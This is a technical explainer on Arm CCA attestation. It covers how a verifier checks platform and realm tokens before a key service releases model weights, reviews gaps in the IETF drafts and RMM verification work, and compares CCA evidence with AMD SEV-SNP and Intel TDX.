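| | Raw public key | Certificate chain |
|---|---|---|
| What the verifier stores | One record per platform key | One root key per vendor, plus any revocation lists |
| Checking a token offline | Works for chips already in its copy of the registry | Works for any chip with a valid chain, including new ones |
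| Revocation | The endorser reports the key as revoked or withdraws its record | The verifier needs an up-to-date revocation list or an online check |
| What outsiders can learn | The two IDs in the token | The two IDs and the certificate |
| When the verifier needs the vendor | Whenever the vendor ships new chips or revokes old ones | Once for the root key, then for revocations |

Storing the registry is fairly easy, since a key record like the example below takes about 300 bytes and a million chips need about 300 MB. Keeping it up to date is harder. If a cloud provider installs new servers on Monday and the verifier doesn't receive their records until Wednesday, the verifier will reject genuine servers for two days. With certificates, it can accept them on Monday.

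Revocation is simpler with a registry than with certificates, because a token fails if the registry has no record of its key. A certificate stays valid until it expires or the verifier receives notice that it was revoked. In both cases, an offline verifier will keep accepting a revoked key until its next update.

Neither route hides which platform key signed a token. Fetching records one at a time can also reveal to the vendor which server somebody is attesting, and when, so verifiers should download the registry in bulk if privacy matters. Frost and colleagues warn that tokens can be used for tracking and recommend that privacy-sensitive deployments use them only to obtain anonymous or pseudonymous keys. A realm could show its token to one trusted verifier, then use the key it receives with everybody else.

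### A key record in CoRIM

The verifier needs a format for the endorser's records. CoRIM is a general format for endorsements and for reference values, which the next section covers. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2025) reached last call in the IETF's working group on attestation. A newer revision, *CoRIM* (Birkholz, 2026), followed in November and is still a draft.

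A CoRIM file can contain several smaller records called CoMIDs. Each has an identifier and a set of "triples", statements that link a subject to information about it. Azure's *corim*, an open-source implementation of version 10, supports nine kinds of triple. An attest-key triple links a platform to the key that verifies its evidence. The endorser can also sign the file using COSE.

Deshpande and Fossati (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Arm's Confidential Computing Architecture (CCA) Endorsements*, apply the format to CCA. Their text is an individual draft and work in progress. Version 04 dates from June and expires on 28 December 2026. This is the core of its key example, shortened:

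```
[
  {
    0: { 0: 560(h'61636d65...30303031') },   / Implementation ID /
    1: 550(h'014ca3e4...8becd296')           / Instance ID /
  },
  [ 554("-----BEGIN PUBLIC KEY-----
         MHYwEAYHKoZIzj0CAQYFK4EEACIDYgAE...") ]
]
```

The tags 560, 550 and 554 mark the type of each value. As text, the Implementation ID is "acme-implementation-id-000000001", which is 32 characters long. The last part is the public key in a common text encoding. Each record can contain only one key.

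Deshpande and Fossati label the key as secp256r1, a 256-bit elliptic curve. Decoding the first line of the key gives a different answer:

```
30 76                       a structure of 118 bytes
   30 10                    the type of key, 16 bytes:
      06 07 2a8648ce3d0201     an elliptic-curve key
      06 05 2b81040022         curve 1.3.132.0.34, which is secp384r1
   03 62 00                 the key itself:
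      04 ...                   a point with two 48-byte coordinates
```

The key's curve number identifies secp384r1, a 384-bit curve, and the key's length matches. A secp256r1 point would have 32-byte coordinates. The sample platform token by Frost and colleagues also has a 96-byte signature, the size a 384-bit curve produces, so the label is probably wrong, not the key. A program that reads the curve from the key will work, but one that relies on the label would reject the key.

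The draft also has larger gaps. Its security considerations section contains only the word "TODO". It doesn't require the endorser to sign the file, so the verifier's operator has to decide how to recognise a genuine one. It doesn't define a record for revoking a key.

### Revoking a key

Arm requires the vendor to revoke a platform's key when the platform is permanently retired, and the key can never be used again. A repair centre may give a retired chip a new identity, but the chip must restart from the provisioning stage with a new key. Arm does not define how a repair centre would do this. Some chips may have no way to get a new key, because the hardware unique key (HUK) is stored in memory that can be written only once.

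Applied literally, the rule conflicts with Arm's advice to use group keys. Retiring one server out of 10,000 would mean revoking the key that the other 9,999 still need. A vendor would more likely rely on another Arm rule, which requires a chip to make its secrets permanently unusable before it enters the decommissioned state. That works when a server is retired in an orderly way, but it doesn't help if a key is stolen.

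Frost and colleagues allow for a verifier to learn that a key is no longer valid, but they do not say who must send the notice, in what format or how quickly. Theft is also hard to detect, because an attacker who copies a platform key can use it on another machine while the original chip keeps working normally.

### The chip maker's and device maker's boot keys

The platform key is only as safe as the firmware that can use it, and the boot keys determine who can sign that firmware. A chip holds hashes of several public keys in permanent memory. Early boot code uses them to check the first images it loads, and those images check the next ones.

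Two companies may have keys in the same chip. The chip maker (CM) usually controls the lowest layers. The device maker (DM), which builds the server, may control the firmware for the main processor and for power management. Coles told Tabata that in some configurations the device maker may have nothing to add.

The optional boot-key claim (2405) lists these hashes. Each entry gives the key's owner, which array of keys is active, the key's position in that array, and the hash. Deshpande and Fossati allow up to eight arrays for each company, with up to six keys in each array. An endorser can supply the expected hashes for all the keys or only for the one in use. Each hash's name gives the key's owner, array, and position, counting from zero, so "cca.rotpk.CM.2.3" is the fourth key in the chip maker's third array.

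The draft is inconsistent about where the hash goes. It places the hash in a field called "cryptokeys" in the expected values, but in "raw-values" when converting a token's claims. A verifier that followed both instructions exactly would compare two different fields and find no match.

Coles described a weakness that the boot-key claim could reveal. A device maker can run its own test code on the chip. If the chip maker has not filled its array of keys, that code could add a new key and select it. The device maker could then sign firmware that the chip would treat as the chip maker's own. The new key's hash would appear in the boot-key claim if the platform includes that claim, and a verifier that knows which hashes to expect could detect the change.

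In one of the two provisioning methods, the chip maker could also decrypt the device maker's secrets, because both companies' bundles use keys derived from the built-in key. The other method prevents this by having the device maker and the chip agree on a new key that the chip maker can't compute.

### Servers with more than one root of trust

A server with two processors has two security engines, each with its own HUK. In Arm's reference design, the engines exchange random values at boot and combine them with the GUK to make a session key. If their GUKs differ, the session keys do not match and the connection fails. Once the engines are connected, one acts as the primary and signs for the whole server.

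The vendor can register a platform key for every processor. If a technician moves a processor to another server, the primary processor there may sign with a different key, but the verifier will still find that key in the registry.

This handshake makes the GUK important even when the platform key comes from the HUK. In Coles's example, an attacker who has learned the GUK emulates the engine on the second processor. The first processor would accept the emulated engine and continue to sign valid platform tokens, even though the second processor might not protect realm memory at all.

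In other designs, the engines may be unable to select a single signer at boot. A realm could then get its token from one processor and later run on the other, for which the verifier has no information. The optional peer signers claim (2406) identifies the other roots of trust on which the realm might run, so that the verifier can check them too. As with the platform config claim, each vendor decides how to encode it.

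### Who vouches for the key

Several companies stand behind one server, and they have different opportunities to deceive the key service:

| Company | What it does | What it could do if dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | Licenses the processor and security-engine designs | Build a flaw into the design |
| Chip maker | Loads the secrets, collects the public keys and chooses the Implementation ID | Endorse a key that it also holds outside any chip |
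| Device maker | May sign some of the firmware | Sign harmful firmware, which the measurements would show |
| Cloud operator | Runs the server | Forge nothing, unless it controls the registry or holds a platform key |

The natural endorser is the chip maker, because it runs the provisioning and knows which keys went into real chips. For MONAKA, that would be Fujitsu. Arm licenses the design but does not need to see any of the keys. Arm's security model describes reporting manufacturing status as a supply-chain role, without assigning it to a particular company.

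A cloud company that designs its own Arm processors may be both endorser and operator. In the running example, the developer wants proof because it does not fully trust the operator. If that operator also endorses the platform keys, it could endorse a key it keeps on a laptop, and the token would not reveal this. The developer would have to rely on something outside the token, such as an independent audit of the factory or a certification of the design.

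The security model and the two drafts include no common Arm root. The CCA profile names contain "arm.com", but they identify a format and don't show that Arm has approved a chip. AMD and Intel each run a certificate chain for their own processors, whereas a CCA verifier needs a separate root key or registry for each chip maker it accepts.

The verifier also needs to know which chip maker may sign records for which Implementation ID. Manufacturers choose these IDs themselves, and neither draft sets up a central list of who owns them. Suppose a verifier trusts two endorsers, Acme and a rival, and accepts any record from either. Someone who steals the rival's signing key can then register a laptop under Acme's Implementation ID. To prevent this, the verifier should accept records for Acme's IDs only from Acme.

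## How a verifier appraises the token and what acceptance shows

A verifier with a trusted registry of platform keys can appraise a CCA token in nine steps. Frost and colleagues describe most of them in version 03 of their draft, which is still a work in progress. The steps below, in order, are for the reference profile with raw public keys and the delegated model.

### The nine steps

1. Decode the token. The verifier unpacks the wrapper and the two signed envelopes, and rejects any profile it was not expecting. The draft requires valid CBOR, which rules out a map with the same label twice. No signature covers the wrapper, so an attacker could add a second entry labelled 0xACD1 with a forged realm token inside. A verifier that tolerated the duplicate might check the signature on the genuine entry and then read the measurements from the forged one.
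2. Find the platform key. The verifier looks up the Implementation ID and Instance ID in its registry and checks that nobody has revoked the key. If it instead accepted a key that came with the token, anyone could sign a platform token on a laptop. If it ignored revocation, a thief could keep using a stolen key.
3. Check the platform signature. Without this check, an attacker could copy a genuine server's IDs into a home-made platform token, list approved firmware and put the hash of their own key in the nonce. All the later checks would pass, because the attacker would have written both sides of each comparison.
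4. Check the binding. The verifier hashes the realm attestation key (RAK) and compares the result with the platform token's nonce. If it skipped this, an attacker could attach a home-made realm token to a genuine platform token.
5. Check the realm signature. The binding covers only the public half of the RAK. Without the signature check, an attacker could take a genuine CCA token, leave the public key alone and overwrite the RIM and the challenge.
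6. Check the challenge. The value in the realm token must be the one for this request, or an attacker could replay an old token. Suppose the realm is meant to put a hash of the nonce and a fresh public key in this field. If nobody compared it, the attacker could send an old token with a public key of their own and receive the model's decryption key.
7. Check the lifecycle state. The verifier accepts values from 0x3000 to 0x30ff. Without this check, it could pass a server on which a debugger can read realm memory. A test for exactly 0x3000 would be too strict, because the draft's own sample token has 0x3003.
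8. Compare the measurements and settings with reference values. Otherwise a genuine chip could be running an RMM with a known flaw, or the realm could contain the attacker's image.
9. Issue a signed result that identifies the request. If the result didn't identify the request, an attacker could obtain a good result for an honest realm and present it on behalf of another.

The list of checks in the draft's verification section doesn't include checking the challenge. A separate section on freshness explains that the nonce claim carries the challenge, but a programmer who worked only from the list might never compare it with the expected value. In the background-check model, the key service creates the challenge, so it has to send the expected value to the verifier or make the comparison itself.

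Frost and colleagues let a verifier report the two debug states as a temporary problem instead of a complete failure. The distinction helps an operator tell a server under repair from a forged one, but the key service should withhold the key in either case.

### A worked example

Deshpande and Fossati give sample reference values in version 04 of their endorsement draft, also a work in progress. In outline, they are:

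```
Platform: acme-implementation-id-000000001
  RSE_BL1_2   9a271f2a...e3ab86aa   signer 53787963...973f7aa3
  RSE_BL2     53c234e5...5bfdd3c3   signer 53787963...973f7aa3
  config      value cfcfcfcf        mask ffffffff

Realm: 311314ab...4e300d49
  cca.rim     311314ab...4e300d49
  cca.rem0    24d5b0a2...3f9a6ab1
  cca.rem1 to cca.rem3, and the personalisation value
```

RSE_BL1_2 and RSE_BL2 are two early boot stages of the Runtime Security Engine. The hashes are the extended measurements, in the same form as in the token, so the verifier can compare them directly with the token's values.

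Suppose the key service receives a token from an Acme server that lists just these two pieces of firmware:

| Step | What the token contains | What the verifier needs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode | Tag 907, two entries, the 2024 profiles | The same | Pass |
| Platform key | Acme's Implementation ID and Instance ID 014ca3e4... | A registered key that nobody has revoked | Found |
| Platform signature | 96 bytes | A valid signature by that key | Pass |
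| Binding | A 32-byte nonce | The SHA-256 hash of the RAK | Equal |
| Realm signature | 96 bytes | A valid signature by the RAK | Pass |
| Challenge | 64 bytes | The value for this request | Equal |
| Lifecycle | 0x3003 | 0x3000 to 0x30ff | Secured |
| Firmware | 9a271f2a... and 53c234e5... | The two reference hashes | Equal |
| Config | cfcfcfcf | cfcfcfcf, in every bit | Equal |
| Realm | RIM 311314ab... | A record for that RIM | Found |
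| Later realm measurements | REM 0 is 24d5b0a2..., and so on | The values in that record | Equal |

The verifier then signs a result in the realm's favour.

The sample mask, ffffffff, makes the verifier compare all 32 bits of the config claim. If Acme stored the memory protection level in the two lowest bits, like vendor A in the earlier example, and the endorser wanted to compare nothing else, the mask would be 00000003:

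| Config in the token | With mask ffffffff | With mask 00000003 |
|---|---|---|
| cfcfcfcf | Match | Match (level 3) |
| cfcfcfdf | No match | Match (level 3) |
| cfcfcfcd | No match | No match (level 1) |

A realm has no name of its own in this scheme, so the verifier looks up its record by RIM. Any record it finds will therefore have a matching RIM. If the image has been altered, the verifier finds no record and must treat that as a failure. Each new version of the image also needs a new record, which contains nothing that links it to the previous version.

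Only the RIM is mandatory in a realm's record. If the owner's boot loader reads a kernel from disk after the realm starts, and the record has no value for REM 0, the verifier will accept any kernel.

The sample CCA token lists thirteen firmware components, including the RMM, but the sample platform record covers only two of them. A verifier that only checked that both reference values appear in the token would accept it whatever the other eleven measurements were. Deshpande and Fossati require a single record to describe all the platform's measurements. The verifier should also reject any component in the token that has no reference value.

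### Boot-key hashes and other mismatches

Version 04 of the endorsement draft still has the mismatch between "cryptokeys" and "raw-values" described in the previous section, so a verifier that followed the draft literally would reject every genuine server for which the endorser had supplied boot-key hashes. An operator might then delete those reference values to get the servers accepted, and lose the check that can reveal an unauthorised boot key. The draft uses "cryptokeys" on both sides of the comparison for firmware signers, and doing the same for boot keys would fix the problem.

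A programmer could also get the hash's name wrong. The part after "cca.rotpk" should be the owner, "CM" or "DM", but the conversion rules take it from a field called "life-cycle", and the accompanying text calls it the lifecycle claim. With the sample token, a programmer who followed the text would produce "cca.rotpk.12291.2.3" instead of "cca.rotpk.CM.2.3".

The conversion rules for realms contain more mistakes. They pass the profile name to the function meant for the RIM, and the platform config to the one meant for the personalisation value. They also require a profile claim in the realm token, which Frost and colleagues make optional. In the sample reference values, the lists of hashes lack a pair of brackets that the formal definition requires.

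In each case, two programmers may guess differently about what the draft means. The conversion also leaves out the lifecycle state, so the verifier has to check that separately.

### Exact hashes or known signers

Frost and colleagues describe several policies for firmware. A verifier can require a specific measurement, accept any release in an approved series, or set a minimum release. It can also accept any firmware from a known signer without checking the measurement.

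Suppose a vendor has issued ten releases of its RMM, and release 7 fixed a flaw that exposed realm memory:

| | Exact hashes of releases 7 to 10 | Any firmware from the vendor's key |
|---|---|---|
| The operator installs release 5 | Rejected | Accepted |
| The vendor issues release 11 | Rejected until the verifier adds its hash | Accepted at once |
| Someone steals the signing key and signs a harmful RMM | Rejected | Accepted |
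| The operator updates from release 8 to 9 without a reboot | Rejected, unless the verifier can replay the log of updates | Accepted |

The main weakness of the signer policy is that it accepts release 5, an old release with a flaw. The vendor's signature on that release is genuine, so a dishonest operator can install it, exploit the flaw and still pass verification. The chip may prevent a return to older firmware, but the verifier would have to learn that from the vendor. The verifier could also check the version string in the token, but that field is optional.

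A developer with valuable model weights should probably require exact hashes for the firmware that can read realm memory, meaning the RMM and the code in the Root world. A signer policy is easier to justify for components that can't read that memory.

The endorsement draft requires a hash in every firmware reference value, so it doesn't directly support a policy of accepting firmware based on its signer. The verifier's operator would have to write that policy separately. Approving several releases also takes many records if each one must describe the whole platform. With two approved releases for each of thirteen components, covering every combination would take 2¹³, or 8,192, records.

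### Attestation results and Veraison

The verifier's result has to be simple enough for a key service to act on. Frost and colleagues map the platform's claims to the eight categories of AR4SI, a general model for attestation results. The firmware measurements inform the ratings for "configuration" and "executables", the Implementation ID and platform config inform "hardware", and the Instance ID informs "instance identity". The ratings for whether outsiders can read the system's memory or storage follow indirectly from the others. The remaining two categories, the file system and the source of data, have no matching claims.

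This mapping includes no realm claims. A verifier that used only the mapping could give a server top ratings even if the realm contained an attacker's image, so the key service needs a separate verdict on the realm.

Veraison, which Frost and colleagues list as an implementation of their draft, is an open-source collection of services and libraries for building verifiers. Its command-line tools include cocli, which builds CoRIM files, and evcli, which can create test tokens and submit them for verification. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports that Veraison handles each kind of hardware in a plugin that runs as a separate process, while Trustee, a verifier from the Confidential Containers project, runs its eleven equivalent components inside the main process. Both verifiers support CCA.

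Even a key service with no verifier of its own shouldn't rely on the address in the token's verification service claim (2400), because an attacker could have written it. It should accept results only from verifiers whose public keys it already holds. It also shouldn't contact an unknown address, since an attacker could use this to make the key service send requests to machines on its internal network.

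### TrustMee: evidence with its own verification code

A verifier must decode a token before it can check any signature, so its decoder has to handle data from attackers. In Trustee, a flaw in the decoder for one kind of hardware could compromise the results for every kind. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues therefore move this code out of the verifier. In their system, TrustMee, the evidence arrives with a program that can check it, or with that program's identifier.

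The program is in WebAssembly, a portable format that web browsers use to run untrusted code in isolation. TrustMee handles a request in this order:

1. It loads the program from its cache, from the request or from a public registry.
2. It hashes the program and checks for a signature on it.
3. It runs the program in a sandbox with a limited amount of computation. The program has no network access unless its signer is on a trusted list.
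4. The program checks the evidence and returns the claims.
5. TrustMee compares the claims with reference values, adds the program's hash and any signer's key, and signs the result.

An attacker can send a program that approves everything, but the policy will not allow its hash. The verifier must choose the policy without relying on the program's output. Otherwise a malicious program could describe its evidence as coming from Intel hardware, and the verifier would judge that evidence under the Intel policy.

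Sadri Sinaki and colleagues built programs for three AMD and Intel technologies and two kinds of software evidence. With the programs already in memory, checking AMD SEV-SNP evidence took 3.67 times as long as in Trustee. When the verifier did the cryptography outside the sandbox, the check took 1.47 times as long as in Trustee, a difference of less than 3 milliseconds. Intel TDX evidence took 3.3% less time than in Trustee, but only because the researchers had switched to a faster library. Ordinary code with the same library was about three times as fast as TrustMee. A program must also be compiled the first time it is used, which took 0.27 seconds for TDX and 0.51 seconds for SEV-SNP.

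The sandbox protects the verifier from a bad program, but it doesn't ensure that the program's answers are correct. If an approved program didn't check the binding between the two CCA tokens, TrustMee would sign the wrong result. Somebody still has to decide which programs and signers to approve. The sandbox could also have flaws, and its compiler has had two on x86 processors that could have let a program escape.

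The researchers name CCA as a platform that TrustMee could support, but they didn't build a program for it. TrustMee treats endorsements that arrive with the evidence as untrusted until the program has checked their signatures. AMD and Intel supply certificate chains for this check, but CCA's reference profile uses raw public keys. A CCA endorser would therefore have to sign its CoRIM files, and the endorsement draft does not require signatures.

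### From an accepted token to a safe secret

When the key service releases the model's decryption key, it relies on more than the nine checks. "The verifier accepted the token" leads to "the weights are safe in this realm" only if all of the following are true:

| Premise | Reason to believe it | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The platform key exists only in a genuine chip | The endorser's record | Somebody copied the key, or the endorser lied |
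| The HES received true measurements | The design of the first boot code | That code has a flaw, which no measurement would show |
| The platform's claims are still true | The firmware's rules for renewing the platform token | The token predates a live update or a debugging session |
| The hardware keeps outsiders away from realm memory | The chip's design and the platform config | An attacker probes the memory modules or uses a side channel |
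| The measured firmware is correct | Reviews, tests and proofs | The RMM or the Monitor has an unknown flaw |
| The realm's own software protects the weights | The developer's review | The model server has a bug, or loads unmeasured code |
| The decryption key reaches this realm and no other | A fresh public key in the challenge | The key service encrypts to a different key |
| The verifier judged correctly | Its operator and its reference values | An attacker added a reference value |

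If the realm passes the weights to a GPU, the developer needs a similar list for the GPU.

Acceptance also applies only to the moment of appraisal. If the key service releases the key at two o'clock and a researcher publishes a flaw in the RMM at four, the verifier can remove that RMM from its reference values and refuse later requests. But the realm that received the key already has the weights.

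### Proofs about the RMM

A measurement identifies the firmware but doesn't show that it works correctly. *Design and Verification of the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) goes beyond testing by giving a machine-checked proof that an early prototype of the RMM and the Monitor protects realms' confidentiality and integrity. Three of the seven authors worked at Arm.

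The proof compares the real system with an imaginary one in which each realm has its own private memory and registers. A short set of rules lists the exceptions, such as memory that a realm deliberately shares with the host. The proof shows that every read in the real system returns the same data as in the imaginary one, whatever the host does. A reader has to trust only the proof checker and the description of the imaginary system, which is about 200 lines long. The proof is 20,600 lines long and covers about 3,700 lines of firmware.

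The work uncovered several bugs, which Arm's developers confirmed:

- The firmware left old values in some registers when it returned control to the hypervisor, which could leak a realm's data.
- The host could make the RMM prepare two pages for the same address in a realm and then swap them, so the realm would see its data change.
- The processor could reorder two steps in the removal of a virtual processor. Another core might then reuse a list that still had an entry in it.
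- When a realm stopped running, the RMM used a page of the host's memory without checking that it still belonged to the host. This could cause a fault and perhaps crash the RMM.

The proof leaves out about 600 lines of start-up code and the cryptography library that the RMM uses for attestation. A mistake in that library could produce a wrong measurement or expose the RAK even if the isolation between realms were perfect. The proof also excludes side channels, physical attacks and the HES.

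The firmware has also changed a lot. The prototype RMM had about 3,500 lines. The MICA researchers' figures for their additions imply that a recent version has about 53,000 lines, although their count may include libraries. The researchers wrote in a later USENIX article that the firmware had become open source and was still evolving. Columbia Engineering's *New computing architecture protects sensitive private data* acknowledges that proofs must be adapted when software is updated.

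Vafeiadi Bila (2024) reported that Arm had also verified the RMM's specification with HOL4, a proof assistant, and a C implementation with CBMC, a model checker. CBMC examines all possible inputs to a piece of code, but follows each loop only up to a set number of iterations. Arm generates the CBMC tests from the specification. For the command that moves a page into the Realm world, a test starts from an arbitrary state with an arbitrary address, runs the command and checks that the RMM either moved the page or returned the right error.

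In *Verifying components of Arm® Confidential Computing Architecture with ESBMC*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) ran eight of these tests with a second model checker, ESBMC. It reported 23 violations that CBMC had missed, across three commands. The researchers had confirmed only one case, in which the code converted a memory address to an integer in an unsafe way, and Arm's developers had already written a fix. CBMC had missed it because of a bug in CBMC itself, so a clean report from one tool is weaker evidence than it may appear.

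Researchers have since proved security properties of version 0.3.0 of TF-RMM, the open-source RMM, without modifying its code. Newer code, such as the code for version 2.0 of the RMM specification, needs further proofs.

A key service benefits from such a proof only if it can confirm that the server runs the version the proof covers. It needs the exact hash of the RMM binary and a way to check that the vendor built that binary from the unmodified verified source. If its policy accepts any RMM from a known signer, the server might be running a version that nobody has verified.

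## How the evidence differs from AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX

Most confidential virtual machines for rent today run on x86 processors, which AMD and Intel make. AMD's technology is SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging), and Intel's is TDX (Trust Domain Extensions). Both keep the host out of a guest's memory and let the guest prove to a key service what it runs, but their evidence looks quite different from a CCA token.

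### AMD's single report

AMD's counterpart to the HES is the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip that starts before the main cores. According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, a primer from the company Confidential.ai (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), the secure processor hashes each page with its address, type and permissions while the host loads the guest. It folds each result into a running hash, much as the RMM does for the RIM. The final 48-byte value is the launch digest.

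Later the guest requests a report and supplies 64 bytes of its choice. The request has to pass through the hypervisor, so the guest encrypts it with a key shared only with the secure processor. In AMD's firmware specification, each message also has a sequence number, which prevents the hypervisor from replaying an old one. A realm doesn't need an encrypted channel for its request because it calls the RMM directly.

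AMD's secure processor fills in a report of about 1 KB and signs it. Every field has a fixed position, so the report needs no labels. The first 672 bytes hold the claims, and the signature follows. The signing key is the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). The secure processor derives it from secrets in the chip and the firmware's version numbers, so a firmware update gives the chip a new key. AMD's root key certifies one intermediate key for each processor family, which certifies that family's VCEKs. A cloud provider can instead load a signing key that AMD issues to the provider. That key's certificate doesn't identify the chip.

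Some fields in an SEV-SNP report have no counterpart in a CCA token. One gives the privilege level of the guest software that requested the report, so a verifier can tell a small trusted component from the guest's main operating system. Another identifies the owner's signing key. The owner can sign the expected launch digest in advance, and the secure processor then refuses to start a guest whose digest differs. A verifier can also accept any image the owner signed, without keeping a list of digests. Version 1.0 of Arm's RMM specification offers neither option, so an altered realm can start, and the verifier finds out when it reads the token.

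### Intel's report and quote

Intel calls a confidential virtual machine a trust domain. Its TDX module isolates and measures trust domains, as the RMM does for realms. When a trust domain requests evidence, the processor creates a report and attaches a message authentication code computed with a key that never leaves the processor. Software on the same machine can have the processor check this code, but a remote verifier can't.

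A second component therefore turns the report into something a verifier can check. *Intel Profile for Remote Attestation* (Beaney, Chinchilla and colleagues, 2026) calls this component a quoting agent. It is usually a quoting enclave, an isolated program that uses Intel's older SGX technology. The enclave checks the report locally and signs its contents with an attestation key, producing a quote. Another Intel enclave certifies the attestation key with the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), for which Intel issues a certificate.

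*EAT profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) attestation result* (Kostal, Dittakavi and colleagues, 2024) lists the quote's main fields. These include a 48-byte measurement of the trust domain's initial contents (MRTD), four registers that software can extend later (RTMR0 to RTMR3), and 64 bytes of custom data. The quote also contains hashes that identify the TDX module and its signer, and 16 bytes of version numbers.

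### The three formats compared

The CCA column follows version 03 of the draft by Frost and colleagues, which is still a work in progress. It assumes the delegated model with raw public keys. The signature counts leave out certificates.

| | Arm CCA | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | Labelled CBOR claims in COSE envelopes | Binary, fixed positions | Binary, fixed positions |
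| Signatures | Two, one on each token | One | Two, one on the quote and one on the key that signed it |
| Who holds the keys | The HES holds the platform key, the RMM the RAK | The secure processor | The quoting enclave holds the attestation key, a second enclave the PCK |
| Guest before it starts | RIM | Launch digest | MRTD |
| Guest after it starts | Four REMs | Nothing in the report | Four RTMRs |
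| Firmware | A hash and a signer for each component | Version numbers and mitigation bits | Hashes for the TDX module and its signer, plus version numbers |
| Verifier's challenge | 64 bytes, in the realm token only | 64 bytes, in the report | 64 bytes, in the quote |
| Root of trust | Each chip maker's registry or root key | AMD's root key | Intel's root key |
| Revocation data | Notices from each endorser, in no set format | AMD's revocation list | Intel's revocation lists and a status for each set of versions |

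The guest rows are the most alike. In all three designs, trusted hardware or firmware hashes the guest as the host builds it, and the guest can add 64 bytes of its own data to the evidence, enough for a SHA-512 hash of a nonce and a fresh public key. Developers can therefore use nearly the same key exchange on all three platforms. AMD's report has no equivalent of the REMs, so a guest that loads its kernel or its weights after launch has to record them another way. It could use a virtual Trusted Platform Module, or put a hash of its own list of measurements into the 64 bytes.

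### Firmware hashes and version numbers

On Milan and Genoa processors, AMD's attestation report describes the platform's firmware with four version numbers, one each for the secure processor's bootloader, its operating system, the SEV-SNP firmware and the main cores' microcode. Newer AMD processors have a fifth. The sample CCA token has thirteen entries, each with a hash and a signer.

Version numbers allow simple policies. In the earlier example, where release 7 of the RMM fixed a flaw, a rule of "7 or later" would reject release 5 and accept release 11 on the day it came out. Beaney and colleagues extend the CoRIM format with comparisons such as "greater than" so that reference values can express such rules. The CCA endorsement draft instead requires a new hash for each release.

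AMD packs the numbers into one 64-bit value, and a verifier that compares the packed values directly could accept a server with outdated firmware. Suppose each number is a single digit, and the minimum is microcode 5, SEV-SNP firmware 3, operating system 2 and bootloader 4, packed as 5324. A server with the value 6124 has newer microcode, but its firmware is 1, below the minimum of 3. The verifier would still accept it because 6124 is larger than 5324. According to Asad and colleagues, the layout also differs between processor families, so the verifier has to know the family before unpacking the numbers.

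A version number also reveals less than a hash. If someone stole a firmware vendor's signing key and signed a harmful build with the current version number, AMD's report would be the same for the good build and the harmful one. In a CCA token the hash would differ, provided that the boot code that measured the firmware was sound. With AMD's report, the developer also has to trust AMD about what a version contains.

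Version 5 of AMD's report supplements the version numbers with two sets of bits that show which fixes for known vulnerabilities were active when the guest started and which are active now. A server can run new firmware without a particular fix being active, and the version number alone would not show this. According to the Linux kernel documentation (2026), the meaning of each bit depends on the platform and the bug, and AMD publishes it in security bulletins. A verifier therefore needs AMD's documents to interpret these bits, just as it needs a CCA vendor's documents to interpret the platform config claim.

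Another reason CCA tokens list components and signers is that the chip maker and the device maker may each sign part of an Arm server's firmware, so no single company's numbering would cover the platform. AMD can number all the firmware in its report because it controls all of it.

### When each platform was last checked

A single signature on AMD's report covers both the 64 bytes of data supplied by the guest and the firmware versions. If those bytes contain the verifier's nonce, the secure processor must have signed the versions after the nonce arrived. The signature on a TDX quote likewise covers both the challenge and the description of the TDX module. CCA's delegated model puts the challenge and the platform description in separately signed tokens, so the platform token can be older than the challenge. The direct model would bring CCA closer to the x86 designs.

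AMD's report also contains more information than a CCA token after a live update. The host can replace the SEV-SNP firmware without a reboot, and the report lists both the versions at the guest's launch and the current ones. If a guest started under release 5 and the host later moved to release 7, the verifier can see both numbers and reject the guest. The report doesn't list any releases in between. A CCA verifier needs the separate log of updates to learn about earlier versions.

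After an update, AMD's certificate service may need time to issue certificates for the new keys. Until then, a server can run release 7, for example, but sign with the key for release 6. The report contains both sets of version numbers, and Asad and colleagues advise verifiers to apply their minimum to the version that produced the key.

### Layers in TDX and CCA

Intel TDX, like CCA, produces evidence in layers, so layering alone does not distinguish CCA from the x86 designs. In TDX, the processor produces a description of the trust domain, and the quoting enclave checks and signs it. Beaney and colleagues describe a longer hierarchy, in which each boot component measures the next until the quoting agent starts.

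TDX and CCA arrange their keys similarly. In TDX, the PCK certifies the attestation key, which signs the quote. In CCA, the platform key signs the platform token, which contains a hash of the public RAK, and the RAK signs the realm token. Anyone who steals the PCK or the platform key can certify a key of their own and sign whatever they like with it.

In TDX, an Intel enclave on the server checks the guest's report, and the verifier receives one signed statement covering both the guest and the TDX module. In CCA, the verifier receives separate statements about the realm and the platform and must itself check that they belong together.

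A TDX verifier also has to check a binding, in this case for the attestation key. The PCK signs a report about the quoting enclave, and that report contains a hash that covers the attestation key. The verifier must check this hash against the key in the quote. Otherwise, an attacker can pair a genuine enclave report with their own key, much as a forger could with an unchecked RAK. The verifier also has to trust the quoting enclave's code, so it must check the enclave's identity.

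### One root or many

A verifier for AMD servers needs one root key, which it should store in advance rather than download each time. AMD's public service supplies the other certificates and the revocation list. Intel runs a similar service. Asad and colleagues write that SEV-SNP replaces trust in many parties with "concentrated trust in one".

That concentration makes a failure at the root damaging. Shen and Qin, in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), used software alone to extract the secret used to derive the VCEK from AMD's Milan processors. An attacker with that secret can forge reports for any firmware version on an affected chip.

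With several CCA vendors, a failure at one need not affect the others' chips, as long as the verifier accepts each endorser only for its own Implementation IDs. But a key service that accepts every vendor is only as safe as the weakest one. A developer can limit this risk by accepting one or two vendors, though this leaves fewer servers to choose from. AMD and Intel usually sell their chips to the cloud operator, so the company that endorses the key is separate from the one the developer distrusts, whereas a CCA chip maker may be the operator itself.

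### Accepting a second CCA vendor

CCA's standard format suggests that a verifier could treat all vendors alike. Suppose a developer has built a verifier for Acme's CCA servers, and a cloud provider now offers servers with another company's CCA chip. The verifier would need these changes:

| Part of the verifier | Change for the second vendor |
|---|---|
| Decoding the token | None |
| Checking signatures | None, unless the chip uses an algorithm that the verifier lacks |
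| Checking the binding and the challenge | None in the delegated model |
| Expected RIM | None, if the RMM version and the host's construction steps are the same |
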